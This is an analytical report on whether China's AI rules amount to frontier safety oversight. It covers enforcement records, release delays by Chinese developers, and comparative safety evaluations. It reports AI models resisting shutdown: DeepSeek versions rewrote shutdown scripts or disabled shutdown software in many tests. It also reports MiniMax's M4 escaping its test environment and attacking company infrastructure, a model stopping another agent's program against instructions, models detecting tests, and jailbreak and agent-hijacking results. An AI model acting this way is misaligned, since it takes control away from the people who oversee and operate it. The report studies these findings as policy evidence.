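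The case of Manus, a Chinese start-up known for its AI agent, better shows what the state can do when it wants to. Rong recounts that Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and that Meta announced in December that it would buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Several Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026, the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the deal and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

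The state used a formal decision about foreign ownership to undo the sale of a company that had already left the country. Nothing in Rong's account suggests that officials thought the agent was dangerous. But after seeing this, other Chinese developers would probably take an informal request seriously too.

In a comparability judgement, such informal power would count as "not shown", and no law obliges officials to use it.

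### Is the release gate already built?

In the headline of *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026), the trade publication Compliance Week asserts that China already has a way to control the release of a dangerous model. Mythos is the Anthropic model that alarmed governments in April 2026 because it could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Anthropic initially gave only selected organisations access. A Chinese "Mythos moment" would presumably come when a Chinese developer had a similar model and somebody had to decide whether to release it.

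The headline is mostly right for a chatbot that runs only on its developer's servers, because the CAC can already keep it from the Chinese public and could add questions about hacking to its tests.

The headline is too strong for open-weight models. A developer can upload weights to a foreign site without a filing, and export registration has no published safety test, so a Chinese developer could release a model with Mythos's abilities without any official checking how well it can hack.

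Webster argues that Beijing has not decided how to balance the benefits of open models against security. Webster points out that controllability was the second theme of Xi Jinping's July speech at the World AI Conference, though some listeners took Xi's support for open source as a final answer, and that Chinese policy routinely insists on both development and security without settling what happens when they conflict.

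Webster considers four reasons why officials might or might not eventually intervene. Many observers expect the Party to fear that dissidents will use open models, but Webster thinks this is unlikely to cause a clampdown, because people in China must verify their identity to reach large audiences online, and running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

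He thinks cyberattacks on China are a more plausible reason. But an attacker needs skilled people and computing power as well as a good model, and China was already vulnerable to foreign intelligence agencies. A demonstration that a model could help create a pathogen might influence China's leaders more. But they could still let developers publish the weights, and only require them to filter the training data or train the model to refuse. A foreign government might find refusal training inadequate for a model that anyone can download and retrain.

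His last reason is timing. Several Chinese experts told Webster that American companies will probably encounter new dangers first, because their models are ahead. He put the lead at roughly six months, which would give Beijing time to see the danger and block the next Chinese release. This is risky for a foreign government to depend on, because the lead may shrink, as it already has in hacking, and an American company might not disclose a dangerous capability it found in an internal model. People might also have downloaded a Chinese model with the same capability before a warning came.

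Webster wrote in August, two months before Announcement No. 48. The draft catalogue partly answers his question, since it favours open release even for the largest models. But his main point holds, because the catalogue is only a draft and officials could later exclude particular models from the automatic licence. In July, Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego forecast that China may eventually find the strongest models "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form" (quoted in Shen (2026), *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy*).

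Compliance Week's headline is about whether China has the means to stop a release, while Webster discusses whether its leaders have decided when to use them. Frontier safety oversight needs both the means and that decision. A European official who finds an unacceptable risk can point to a legal duty the developer has failed to meet, but a Chinese official would have to find a breach of some other rule or persuade superiors to intervene.

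### The GLM-5.3 delay

In August 2026, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. It warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. The company had deliberately trained the model to find and exploit such flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. During the delay, only selected security partners could use the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

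The evidence suggests that Z.ai made this decision itself. It announced the delay, chose its length and decided who would get early access, and Axios mentions no order from the state. The state may have made a private request, since the commerce ministry had consulted Z.ai among other companies. But Z.ai also had commercial reasons to draw attention to the model's hacking skill. It presented the model as a benefit to defenders and published a list of more than 2,400 flaws that its models had found.

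A delay can give defenders time to fix some of those flaws before attackers get the same tool. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model after its release.

The weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were available for download by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Less than a week earlier, the commerce ministry had proposed restricting AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, which Z.ai had trained the model to do. The registration duty came too late if Z.ai published the weights before 16 October. Z.ai may have had to register if it published them later, but nothing in the announcement would have required it to show that its new safeguards worked.

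The Chinese system came closest to a real test when a developer publicly warned that its own model was dangerous enough to delay, then released it anyway. No Chinese authority is known to have examined the model, set conditions for its release or asked for the test results. California and Europe might not have stopped the release either, but both expect large developers to report on a new model's risks.

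### Limits that companies set themselves

Other Chinese developers have since announced their own restrictions. Around the start of December, DeepSeek published a risk management policy on its website. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sets stricter safety requirements for releasing the company's most advanced models, according to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*. The article appeared in Global Times, a Party-run newspaper with an interest in showing Chinese companies as responsible, and doesn't specify what test result would stop a release.

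No Chinese rule is known to require such a policy. The policy's four categories, and the term "systemic risk", closely match those in the European code. Foreign companies that put their models on the European market must comply with the AI Act even if they have not signed the code, so the policy may be a response to European rules more than to Chinese ones. Chinese courts may be another influence. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that, under official commentary on a recent Supreme People's Court opinion, developers and providers are expected to take more care as their systems become more autonomous. A written policy could help a company show that it had been careful.

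MiniMax went further with M4, a 2.7-trillion-parameter model. The company said that during testing and training, M4 had broken published encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken before, and had combined software flaws to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax strengthened its internal defences, restricted some of M4's capabilities in the public version and offered them separately to a few Chinese research institutions.

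This is much the same behaviour that TC260 had described in its framework three months earlier. It happened inside a Chinese laboratory before release, when the filing rules don't apply. Ma doesn't mention a report to any authority. Liu Wei, a professor at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told the newspaper that the companies' new limits were "self-initiated".

DeepSeek could relax its policy tomorrow, or ignore it for one important release, without breaking any known Chinese rule.

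## What the enforcement record shows

In the cases Chinese regulators published in 2025 and 2026, they usually punished AI companies for leaving out a label, skipping an assessment or filing, or letting forbidden content through. No published case was based on a model's biological or cyber capabilities.

### What regulators can impose

Article 21 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023) adds few penalties of its own. Regulators first apply the penalties in higher laws, chiefly those on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. If no higher law covers the violation, regulators can warn the provider, criticise it publicly, order it to correct the problem by a deadline and, if the violation is serious or the provider refuses to comply, suspend the service. Violations can also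 lead to police penalties or criminal charges.

The April 2023 draft of the generative AI rules included fines and the power to end a service permanently. The final text dropped both, as the accounting firm PwC (2023) explains in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* ("The Interim Measures arrive"). PwC takes the change as a sign that regulators prefer to guide companies into compliance first.

A company that breaks only the Interim Measures risks little more than a warning for a first, minor violation. By contrast, the amended Cybersecurity Law raised the maximum fine for serious violations to 10 million yuan, or about $1.49 million (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*). This is close to California's maximum for a single violation and far below Europe's. The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover, so a frontier developer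 could be fined more for mishandling customers' data than for launching a chatbot without filing it.

Regulators can impose a fine, however heavy, only when a developer has broken a legal duty. None of these laws is known to require developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities.

### The published cases

| Date | Violation | Sanction | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2025 | Apps without the required AI labels | Warnings, orders to correct, removal from app stores | Labelling rules |
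| February 2026 | Unlabelled AI content, including impersonation of public figures | Penalties for 13,421 accounts; removal of over 543,000 items | Labelling requirements |
| 28 April 2026 | Poor labelling by Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng AI | Inquiries, orders to correct, warnings, penalties for individuals | Cybersecurity Law, Interim Measures, labelling rules |
| August 2026 (date of report) | App offered to the public without filing or registration | Order to correct | Filing and registration requirements |
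| 2 September 2026 | AI agents with sexual content and other material harmful to minors | Warnings, fines, removal or closure for those that refused to correct it | None named |
| 15 September 2026 | Sichuan mini-program without labels or a security assessment | Taken offline | Deep synthesis, labelling and 2018 assessment rules |
| 15 September 2026 | Two Jiangsu websites without a security assessment | Order to correct, warning, discipline for those responsible | Interim Measures and 2018 assessment rules |

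Failure to label AI-generated content is the most common offence. Digital Policy Alert documents the November 2025 case, and TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) covers the February case. According to Digital Policy Alert, the CAC confirmed in July 2026 that short-video platforms had acted over labelling failures. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's tougher enforcement to labelling requirements and new sector-specific rules.

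In the April case, the CAC was willing to publicly penalize one of China's largest AI developers over missing labels on AI-generated content. It named ByteDance's apps Jianying and Maoxiang and its website Jimeng AI but gave no details of the penalties, Reuters reported. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) lists no fine among the measures. The CAC could in principle have imposed one, because it also cited the Cybersecurity Law, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026).

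The two cases of 15 September come from a list of ten that the CAC published as *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* ("Typical recent enforcement cases in cybersecurity and other fields", 2026). The Jiangsu company ran "API transit stations", websites that pass users' questions on to models from several other companies. Such relays matter for frontier safety because a reseller that passes on anyone's questions can let people get around a developer's checks on its customers. The CAC can evidently act against a relay that skips its assessment, but the danger it named in both the Sichuan and the Jiangsu case was "content security risk".

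The other eight cases on the list concern ordinary cybersecurity and personal data. Regulators imposed fines in six of them but in neither of the two AI cases. The legal grounds probably explain part of the difference, since the CAC cited statutes in all eight ordinary cases but only departmental rules in the AI cases.

Regulators have also acted on unfiled services. *企业AI备案了吗？* ("Has your company filed its AI?"), by the lawyers Zhu Kai and Lü Pinyi of the firm Jincheng Tongda (2026), describes a company that built a question-and-answer function on a model another company had already filed. It assumed that it needed no paperwork, but the local CAC office told it to file or register. In Chongqing, regulators penalised four providers under the generative AI rules and the Cybersecurity Law, according to MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content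 violations*.

These cases show that the duty to file has some force, since a company that ignores it can lose its service or receive a public warning. But when officials punish a company for a missing assessment, they enforce only what the assessment covers, and the basic requirements standard has no separate test for weapons, cyberattack or loss of control.

### Two useful precedents from outside AI

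Two of the ordinary cybersecurity cases may be more relevant to frontier safety than the AI cases. In one, a Shanghai electronics company had left a weak administrator password on its website for years, and in April 2026 attackers used the site to spread illegal content. The CAC's local office fined the company for failing to protect its network, and also for responding late and not promptly reporting the attack to the authorities.

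In Anhui, a data company left more than 2,400 internal documents in a database that outsiders could open without authorisation, and somebody stole them. The local office fined the company and the manager directly responsible.

The duties in these cases apply whether or not a company offers a chatbot to the public. An AI laboratory also runs networks and stores valuable files, so regulators could use the same laws to punish it for leaving model weights exposed or hiding a break-in. That would give China a binding basis for parts of two functions on the yardstick, weight security and incident reporting, even for models that never go through filing.

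These precedents are limited because neither company was an AI developer, and avoiding weak passwords is a much lower standard than defending against a skilled team with months to prepare. It is unclear whether the reporting duty covers an attack by a company's own model, such as M4's attack on company infrastructure that MiniMax described. A published case against an AI laboratory on these grounds would be better evidence of frontier safety oversight than any number of labelling cases.

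### Eleven million deleted items

In April, the CAC began its largest effort of 2026, a campaign against the misuse of AI. The following totals come from its notices on the first phase, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), and the second (2026).

| | Phase one, announced 6 July | Phase two, announced 2 September |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Unfiled models, weak content filters, data poisoning, missing labels | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors |
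| Items removed | Over 6 million | Over 5.61 million |
| Accounts penalised | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |
| Websites, apps and other AI products | Over 14,000 | Over 2,400 |

The September figures also appear in Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). They must cover only the second phase, because a running total for the whole campaign could not be lower than the July figure.

These totals reflect an impressive clean-up of the internet, but they are a poor measure of oversight of model developers because they count items and accounts. An item is typically a post, picture or video, and an account usually belongs to someone who used an AI tool, not to the company that built it. Of the examples the CAC published for the second phase, 23 were social media accounts and only four were platforms offering AI agents. Some of the account holders had used AI to rewrite classic novels with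 lurid plots. Others had faked disaster scenes, put celebrities' faces on vulgar dances or made disturbing cartoons for children.

Stopping such abuse can protect people, especially children and victims of impersonation. But if the CAC had made an AI lab fix a model that could design pathogens, this would have added at most one to the totals. The totals don't measure how closely a government supervises frontier developers, because it could delete ten million fake videos without ever reviewing a developer's test results.

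The first phase's count of 14,000 AI products looks more relevant, because unfiled models were among the targets. But it is more than six times the 2,200 services and applications that the CAC had listed as filed or registered by the end of October. China has only a handful of developers near the frontier, so nearly all of these products must have been small apps, websites and agents. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) reports 10,740 Chinese companies in AI and related fields and over 700 million generative AI users.

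A few details in the first notice do concern developers. The office in Zhejiang, where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based, examined companies' content review and the safety of their training data, and had them make corrections and retest frequently. Regulators also removed nine open-source datasets during the first phase, though the CAC didn't explain what was wrong with them. Zhipu AI built a system to catch users who disguise their intentions over several turns of a conversation, a tactic for which the basic requirements standard includes no test.

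The notice comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk where the CAC credits MiniMax with detecting and blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software. This was the company's own work and involved no penalty, but the CAC's praise suggests that officials count malware among the misuse they want companies to prevent.

### Police inspections of filed models

The Ministry of Public Security has begun checking services after the CAC clears them. During 2026, its cybersecurity bureau had local police inspect filed or registered large models and services. The bureau published its conclusions on 6 December in *生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* ("The safety of generative AI needs us all to protect it", 2026), which National Business Daily reprinted.

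The bureau called filing "an entry procedure, not a proof of safety". It found that most operators still focused their protective effort on making models "say fewer wrong things" and had no verifiable control over outputs or over how data moved and who used it. The bureau also criticised companies that buy security equipment but don't use it, or write rules but don't follow them. It warned that if a company can't show it has carried out a rule, police may treat that rule as evidence of poor management.

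The police findings are a Chinese authority's own judgement of services that had passed the process a foreign government might want to rely on. They somewhat support the suspicion that content tests draw effort away from other kinds of safety. But the police focused mostly on ordinary data and network security, so their findings don't show how the same companies handle dangerous capabilities.

In one recommendation, the bureau goes further and asks companies to recognise and block the intent behind "high-risk generation requests" and to check why users want sensitive answers. It didn't define the term, which would cover a request for a political leaflet as well as a request for help with a nerve agent. It also didn't publish which models the police inspected, how many failed or whether anyone paid a fine.

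### What the courts add

Courts can hold companies liable where regulators have no specific rule. Yablonskaya reports that, under the official commentary on the Supreme People's Court's 2026 opinion, companies are expected to take more care when their AI systems are more autonomous. A laboratory that released an agent without testing whether it obeys a shutdown command might then struggle to argue that it had been careful. A judge could consult TC260's framework to decide what a careful company would have done, though no judge is known to have used it this way.

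Actual cases have been more ordinary. The law firm Merits & Tree listed two in its January 2026 monthly: China's first lawsuit over harm from an AI "hallucination" (a false answer presented as fact), and the appeal hearing in the first criminal conviction of an AI service provider over obscene content. Both concern content, though the second shows that the people behind an AI service can face criminal punishment.

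Liability is a weak defence against catastrophe because victims can sue only after the harm. No developer could pay for mass casualties, and victims of an attack that used downloaded weights would struggle to prove which model had helped. Victims abroad would also find it hard to sue in a Chinese court. The court's opinion may encourage caution, especially where harm is small and easy to trace, but it gives the CAC no power to inspect a laboratory or stop a release.

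### Looking for a sanction over a dangerous capability

Neither the cases in the CAC's notices of July and September 2026 nor the labelling cases involve a penalty for weapons, cyberattack or loss-of-control risk. A news search for sanctions over biochemical weapons, explosives or high-risk generation also found none. The search did not cover cyberattack or loss of control, so the finding for those two risks rests on the published cases alone. No refusal or recall on such grounds has come to light, but the CAC publishes only successful filings.

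The CAC also selects these cases as "typical" ones, as a lesson to other companies, and it withholds the names of most offenders. Local offices handle many more cases, and a short notice may describe a violation too vaguely to show what happened. For example, "content security risk" could in theory mean that a chatbot gave out bomb-making instructions.

The absence has three possible explanations. Officials may not be enforcing anything on these risks, companies may not have broken any rules, or the CAC may catch dangerous models before launch, when it has no reason to announce a case.

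The second explanation is true in a narrow sense, because a company can hardly violate a duty that doesn't exist. That doesn't mean the models are harmless. Officials had something to investigate whether or not anyone had broken a rule, because Z.ai itself warned that GLM-5.3 was good enough at hacking to justify a delay, and MiniMax reported that M4 had escaped its test environment.

The explanation most favourable to China is that officials screen for risks such as pathogens and malware before launch, and a lack of public reports alone can't refute it. But political screening is also secret, and it became known quickly. By 2024, applicants had described it to reporters and lawyers, and NetEase was advising clients on how to pass. If officials routinely asked about pathogens or malware, some of the companies behind the more than 1,200 filed services would probably have noticed, and consultants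 would probably have sold help with those questions too.

This argument is weaker for a small, confidential programme covering only the strongest models, because perhaps five or ten companies would know about it and all of them would have good reason to keep quiet. The police findings are still not very reassuring, because inspectors found security weaknesses in services that had already passed the CAC's review.

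Regulators could also keep enforcement secret after launch. Chinese law requires agencies to publish penalty decisions that have a certain social influence, and the ByteDance case shows that a company's size doesn't protect it from publicity. But in a case about weapons, officials could classify the details as state secrets or settle the matter with a private instruction.

The absence of enforcement cases fits best with a system that doesn't routinely look for these dangers. The main evidence for that conclusion is that China's published rules don't tell anyone to look, and the missing cases add only a little. It would be unfair to treat the absence as a uniquely Chinese failure, since frontier rules in Europe and California are young, and California's suit over the Hugging Face hack rests on older, general laws. Unlike Chinese regulators, however, European and Californian regulators have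 a written duty concerning catastrophic risk to enforce.

### The records a foreign judge should request

A foreign government could learn much more from a few files than from another set of campaign totals. It wouldn't need to see the CAC's secret questions or any company's source code.

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Reasons for refusing or returning filings, sorted by topic | Whether officials have ever held back a model over a dangerous capability |
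| Topics, dates and results of official tests on the ten most capable models | Whether officials looked for weapons, cyberattack and loss-of-control risks |
| Police inspection findings from 2026, by model | Whether inspections reached frontier developers and covered more than content and data |
| Incident reports from AI developers, with the official response | Whether the authorities hear about escapes, thefts and near misses |
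| Full penalty decisions in cases of "content security risk" | Whether any of them involved weapons or malware |
| Instructions to delay or restrict a release | Whether officials use informal powers for safety reasons |

The test records are the most important evidence. If they show serious tests and some failures that developers then had to fix, the CAC is screening models before launch. If every model passed, the models may be safe or the tests may be too easy, so anyone assessing the rules should repeat a few of the tests. If there are no such tests, the lack of sanctions means that nobody was enforcing the rules.

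The judge would also need to know whether the files were complete. One way to check is to ask about events that are already public. Officials who had been monitoring frontier risks should have some record of Z.ai's decision to delay GLM-5.3, of M4's attack on MiniMax's own systems, and of Kimi K3 getting around a British test environment. If they had no record of any of the three, it would be hard to believe that a confidential oversight programme was working.

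China would have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this material, since a detailed account of how a model failed a weapons test could help someone misuse the model. Officials could let a small foreign team read the files in Beijing with company names and technical details removed. The team could then pick several models at random and ask for the complete record of each, so the CAC could not prepare only its best examples.

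## Whether the rules make Chinese models safer

Even without seeing official files, a foreign government can learn something about China's rules by testing Chinese models, many of which are free to download. If the rules reduce catastrophic risk, Chinese models should behave more safely than they would have without the rules.

### What to compare

Nobody can observe the model that DeepSeek would have built in a China without filing rules, so researchers have to find a substitute for it. Three comparisons help:

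- Political and dangerous requests to the same model. A rule about politics should make Chinese models refuse more political questions than foreign models do. A rule about catastrophe should do the same for requests about weapons and cyberattacks.
- The same model on a Chinese service and on a computer abroad. Any difference should come from the filters that the provider adds in China.
- Chinese and foreign models of similar capability. Otherwise a rule may get credit for harmlessness that is really weakness, since a model that knows no chemistry is no help to a poisoner.

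### Political questions

The best-documented effect concerns politics. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. They took the topics from events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. For most models, they asked every question in 100 separate conversations. These are the refusal rates in Chinese:

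| Model | Year of model | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | About 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |
| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0% to 2.8% |

The Chinese models also gave more answers that were completely wrong. DeepSeek did so about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models in that part of the study. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

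Pan and Xu checked whether something other than censorship could explain the gap. Thirty of their questions were on less sensitive subjects, and the Chinese models refused far fewer of those, so general technical weakness can't fully explain the gap. They also asked most of the models the same questions in English. Switching to English mattered much less than the model's country of origin, but it should have made a large difference if the Chinese models had only absorbed omissions in Chinese-language text.

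Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM that predates the Interim Measures, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. It refused far less often than the later Chinese models, while the American models hardly changed over the same period. However, ChatGLM has academic origins, which may have made it less cautious, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that regulation caused the refusals.

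CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, asked models about political subjects and counted how many of the Communist Party's talking points their answers agreed with. Language mattered more on this measure than it did for refusals. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in November 2025, agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English.

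A model can pick up the Party's views from its training text, even without any rule about its answers. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* reports evidence of censorship bias in every model it covers. According to Fortune (2026), China's controlled information system may also affect Western models, though there is no evidence that Beijing deliberately manipulated them. Refusals are therefore better evidence of regulation than agreement with the Party line. The American models almost never refused, even in Chinese.

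The political controls also affect harmless questions. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* explains that a model can stay under the standard's 5% limit on wrongful refusals and still refuse many harmless questions related to sensitive topics.

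Chinese developers can evidently train a model to avoid a subject, and they probably do so because the state expects it. If the state had been equally insistent about nerve agents or malware, similar tests should show models avoiding those subjects too.

### Dangerous requests

CAISI's first large evaluation of Chinese models suggests that the rules have not made DeepSeek's models as safe as American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. When the evaluators sent overtly malicious requests using a common *jailbreak*, a technique for getting around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

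They also tested *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker plants instructions that divert a software agent from its user's task. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

In the same evaluation, which iHLS says included 190 political questions, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as the American ones. So the DeepSeek models were more compliant with Beijing on politics and less resistant to criminal misuse, as one would expect from rules that set detailed tests for political content and none for criminal misuse. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the evaluators used a jailbreak for the malicious requests and apparently asked the political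 questions directly.

Newer Chinese models have done somewhat better. In July, CAISI (2026) finished assessing Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which it considered probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It judged the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the full report, CAISI called GLM-5.2's safeguards mixed. They allowed the model to help develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models, but GLM-5.2 may be more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models.

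The American and British institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, shortly before Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two main tests. In one, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. In the other, they attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a job that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

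| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the Chrome flaws | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Chrome flaws that gave full control to run any code | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | Not given | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than the best American models, but it can sometimes attack a small, poorly defended network on its own. It succeeded in one of ten attempts on a simulated network, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would usually be harder to attack.

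The institutes report that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. The table compares capability, so it doesn't show that American models are safer. The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their maximum capability, but the public versions keep those safeguards on. China's rules don't explain Kimi K3's lower scores, since no Chinese rule limits how well a model may hack.

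CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier in April. Its published evaluation covers the model's capability and cost but includes no safeguard tests.

### What Chinese evaluators found

The first report from Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covered the third quarter of 2025 and models from 15 leading developers, including Chinese and American ones. It measured capability and safety in four areas and published a risk index for each. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the highest index rose in a year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for cyberattack and 17% for chemistry.

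The cyberattack, biology and chemistry indices for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen rose early and then fell, while Tencent's Hunyuan models became much riskier in biology. All four companies face the same national rules, so the rules alone can't explain the differences.

The platform also tested how often models refused harmful requests. On one set of biology questions, only 15% of all the models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time. In another test, which used 31 jailbreak methods, only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 out of 100. This result puts Chinese models behind those of the two leading American companies, though not necessarily behind other foreign models.

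In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the platform's first-quarter results showed safeguards against misuse improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. This is roughly what one would expect from the Chinese rules. A company that has built filters and refusal training for political questions can reuse them against requests for help with weapons, but they do little to make an agent accept being shut down. However, the platform also tracks foreign developers, whose models could show the same split for other reasons. Crediting the rules would require evidence that misuse safeguards improved faster in Chinese models than in comparable foreign ones.

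By August, the newsletter was reporting that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched version 2.0 of the platform in July, so changes in measurement may explain some of the increase.

In November, Concordia AI published its most detailed public test of a single Chinese model, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). It assesses the August version of the model and compares it with the April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers ran the August version with and without *guardrails*, the extra protections that a provider can put around a model.

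| Test of the August version | Without guardrails | With guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrote a shutdown script to avoid being shut down | 40% of relevant cases | 12% |
| Safety under attacks that adapt to the model's defences | Fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 | 18.2 to 47.3 points better |

The August version was substantially safer than the April one, and its dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of the strongest open-weight and closed models. It could help users find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It outperformed human experts on some biology tests. Concordia AI stresses that weaker dangerous capabilities do not necessarily make a model less risky to release.

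Another Beijing group, Fangcun AI, ran 34 evaluations of agents using the smaller DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. When testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. In a long task, it also stopped another agent's program to free up memory, even though it had been told not to interfere.

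Both groups found that the models often recognised when they were being tested, so they might behave differently in real use. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese rules already deal with loss of control. The filing standard has no test for resistance to shutdown, so a model could disable every shutdown script it encountered and still meet it.

### How the companies compare

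Model tests give little evidence of how a company makes decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on practices such as risk assessment, governance and disclosure. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators, collected up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France received failing grades.

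Mistral scored lowest, although it had signed the European code of practice. Its score shows that weak safety practice isn't limited to China, and that a company can formally accept good rules and still do poorly on safety. It doesn't show that the European rules fail, because the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models.

All three Chinese companies failed the risk assessment section, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities. The reviewers also criticised them for leaving strategy on the most extreme risks to the government, which the index calls "complete passivity". The Future of Life Institute adds that their ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than their own safety leadership. This limits the index's value as evidence about the rules, since points earned for being regulated can't show that the regulation works.

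The index also rewards disclosure. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, so any good work they had kept private would have raised their scores little. DeepSeek has since published a risk policy and paid for the Concordia evaluation, but the reviewers had neither in June.

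### Who is doing the judging

The US government has a stake in how Chinese models perform. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, described it as comparing "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "American AI dominates". President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models. CAISI's test for political bias covers Chinese Communist Party narratives, and NIST mentions no similar test for US government narratives.

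These interests could distort the results in either direction. Low capability scores for Chinese models make American companies look better, while alarming safety results support restrictions on their Chinese competitors. An evaluator can also bias a comparison unintentionally through its choice of tests.

CAISI has taken some precautions against this. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it committed to its tests in advance, ran the model itself on cloud-based chips and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check for errors. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, a finding unlikely to help American sales. The British institute took part in the Kimi K3 assessment, which provides another check, though Britain is a close American ally.

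DeepSeek commissioned and paid for Concordia's evaluation, and Concordia offers consulting, so it has reason to stay on good terms with developers. It still published unflattering results, and it says that its fee was agreed in advance regardless of the outcome and that DeepSeek couldn't review or veto the findings. Fangcun took no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, but Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, reports that it helped Tencent, another Chinese developer, test the Hy4 model before release. Axios points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, so companies everywhere may find its reviewers' standards severe.

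Findings are most reliable when evaluators with opposing interests agree on them. An American agency and a Beijing consultancy that DeepSeek was paying both found that attackers could get around the safeguards of DeepSeek models. Stan adds that the American research group FAR.AI called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas. Evaluators agree less on how far Chinese models trail American ones, because the answer depends on which tests they use. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about two months behind rather than eight.

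### What else could explain the gap

Even if it is measured correctly, the safety gap between Chinese and American models is not a measure of what Chinese rules achieve. Without those rules, a Chinese company might have built a safer model or a more dangerous one, and a comparison with American models can't show which.

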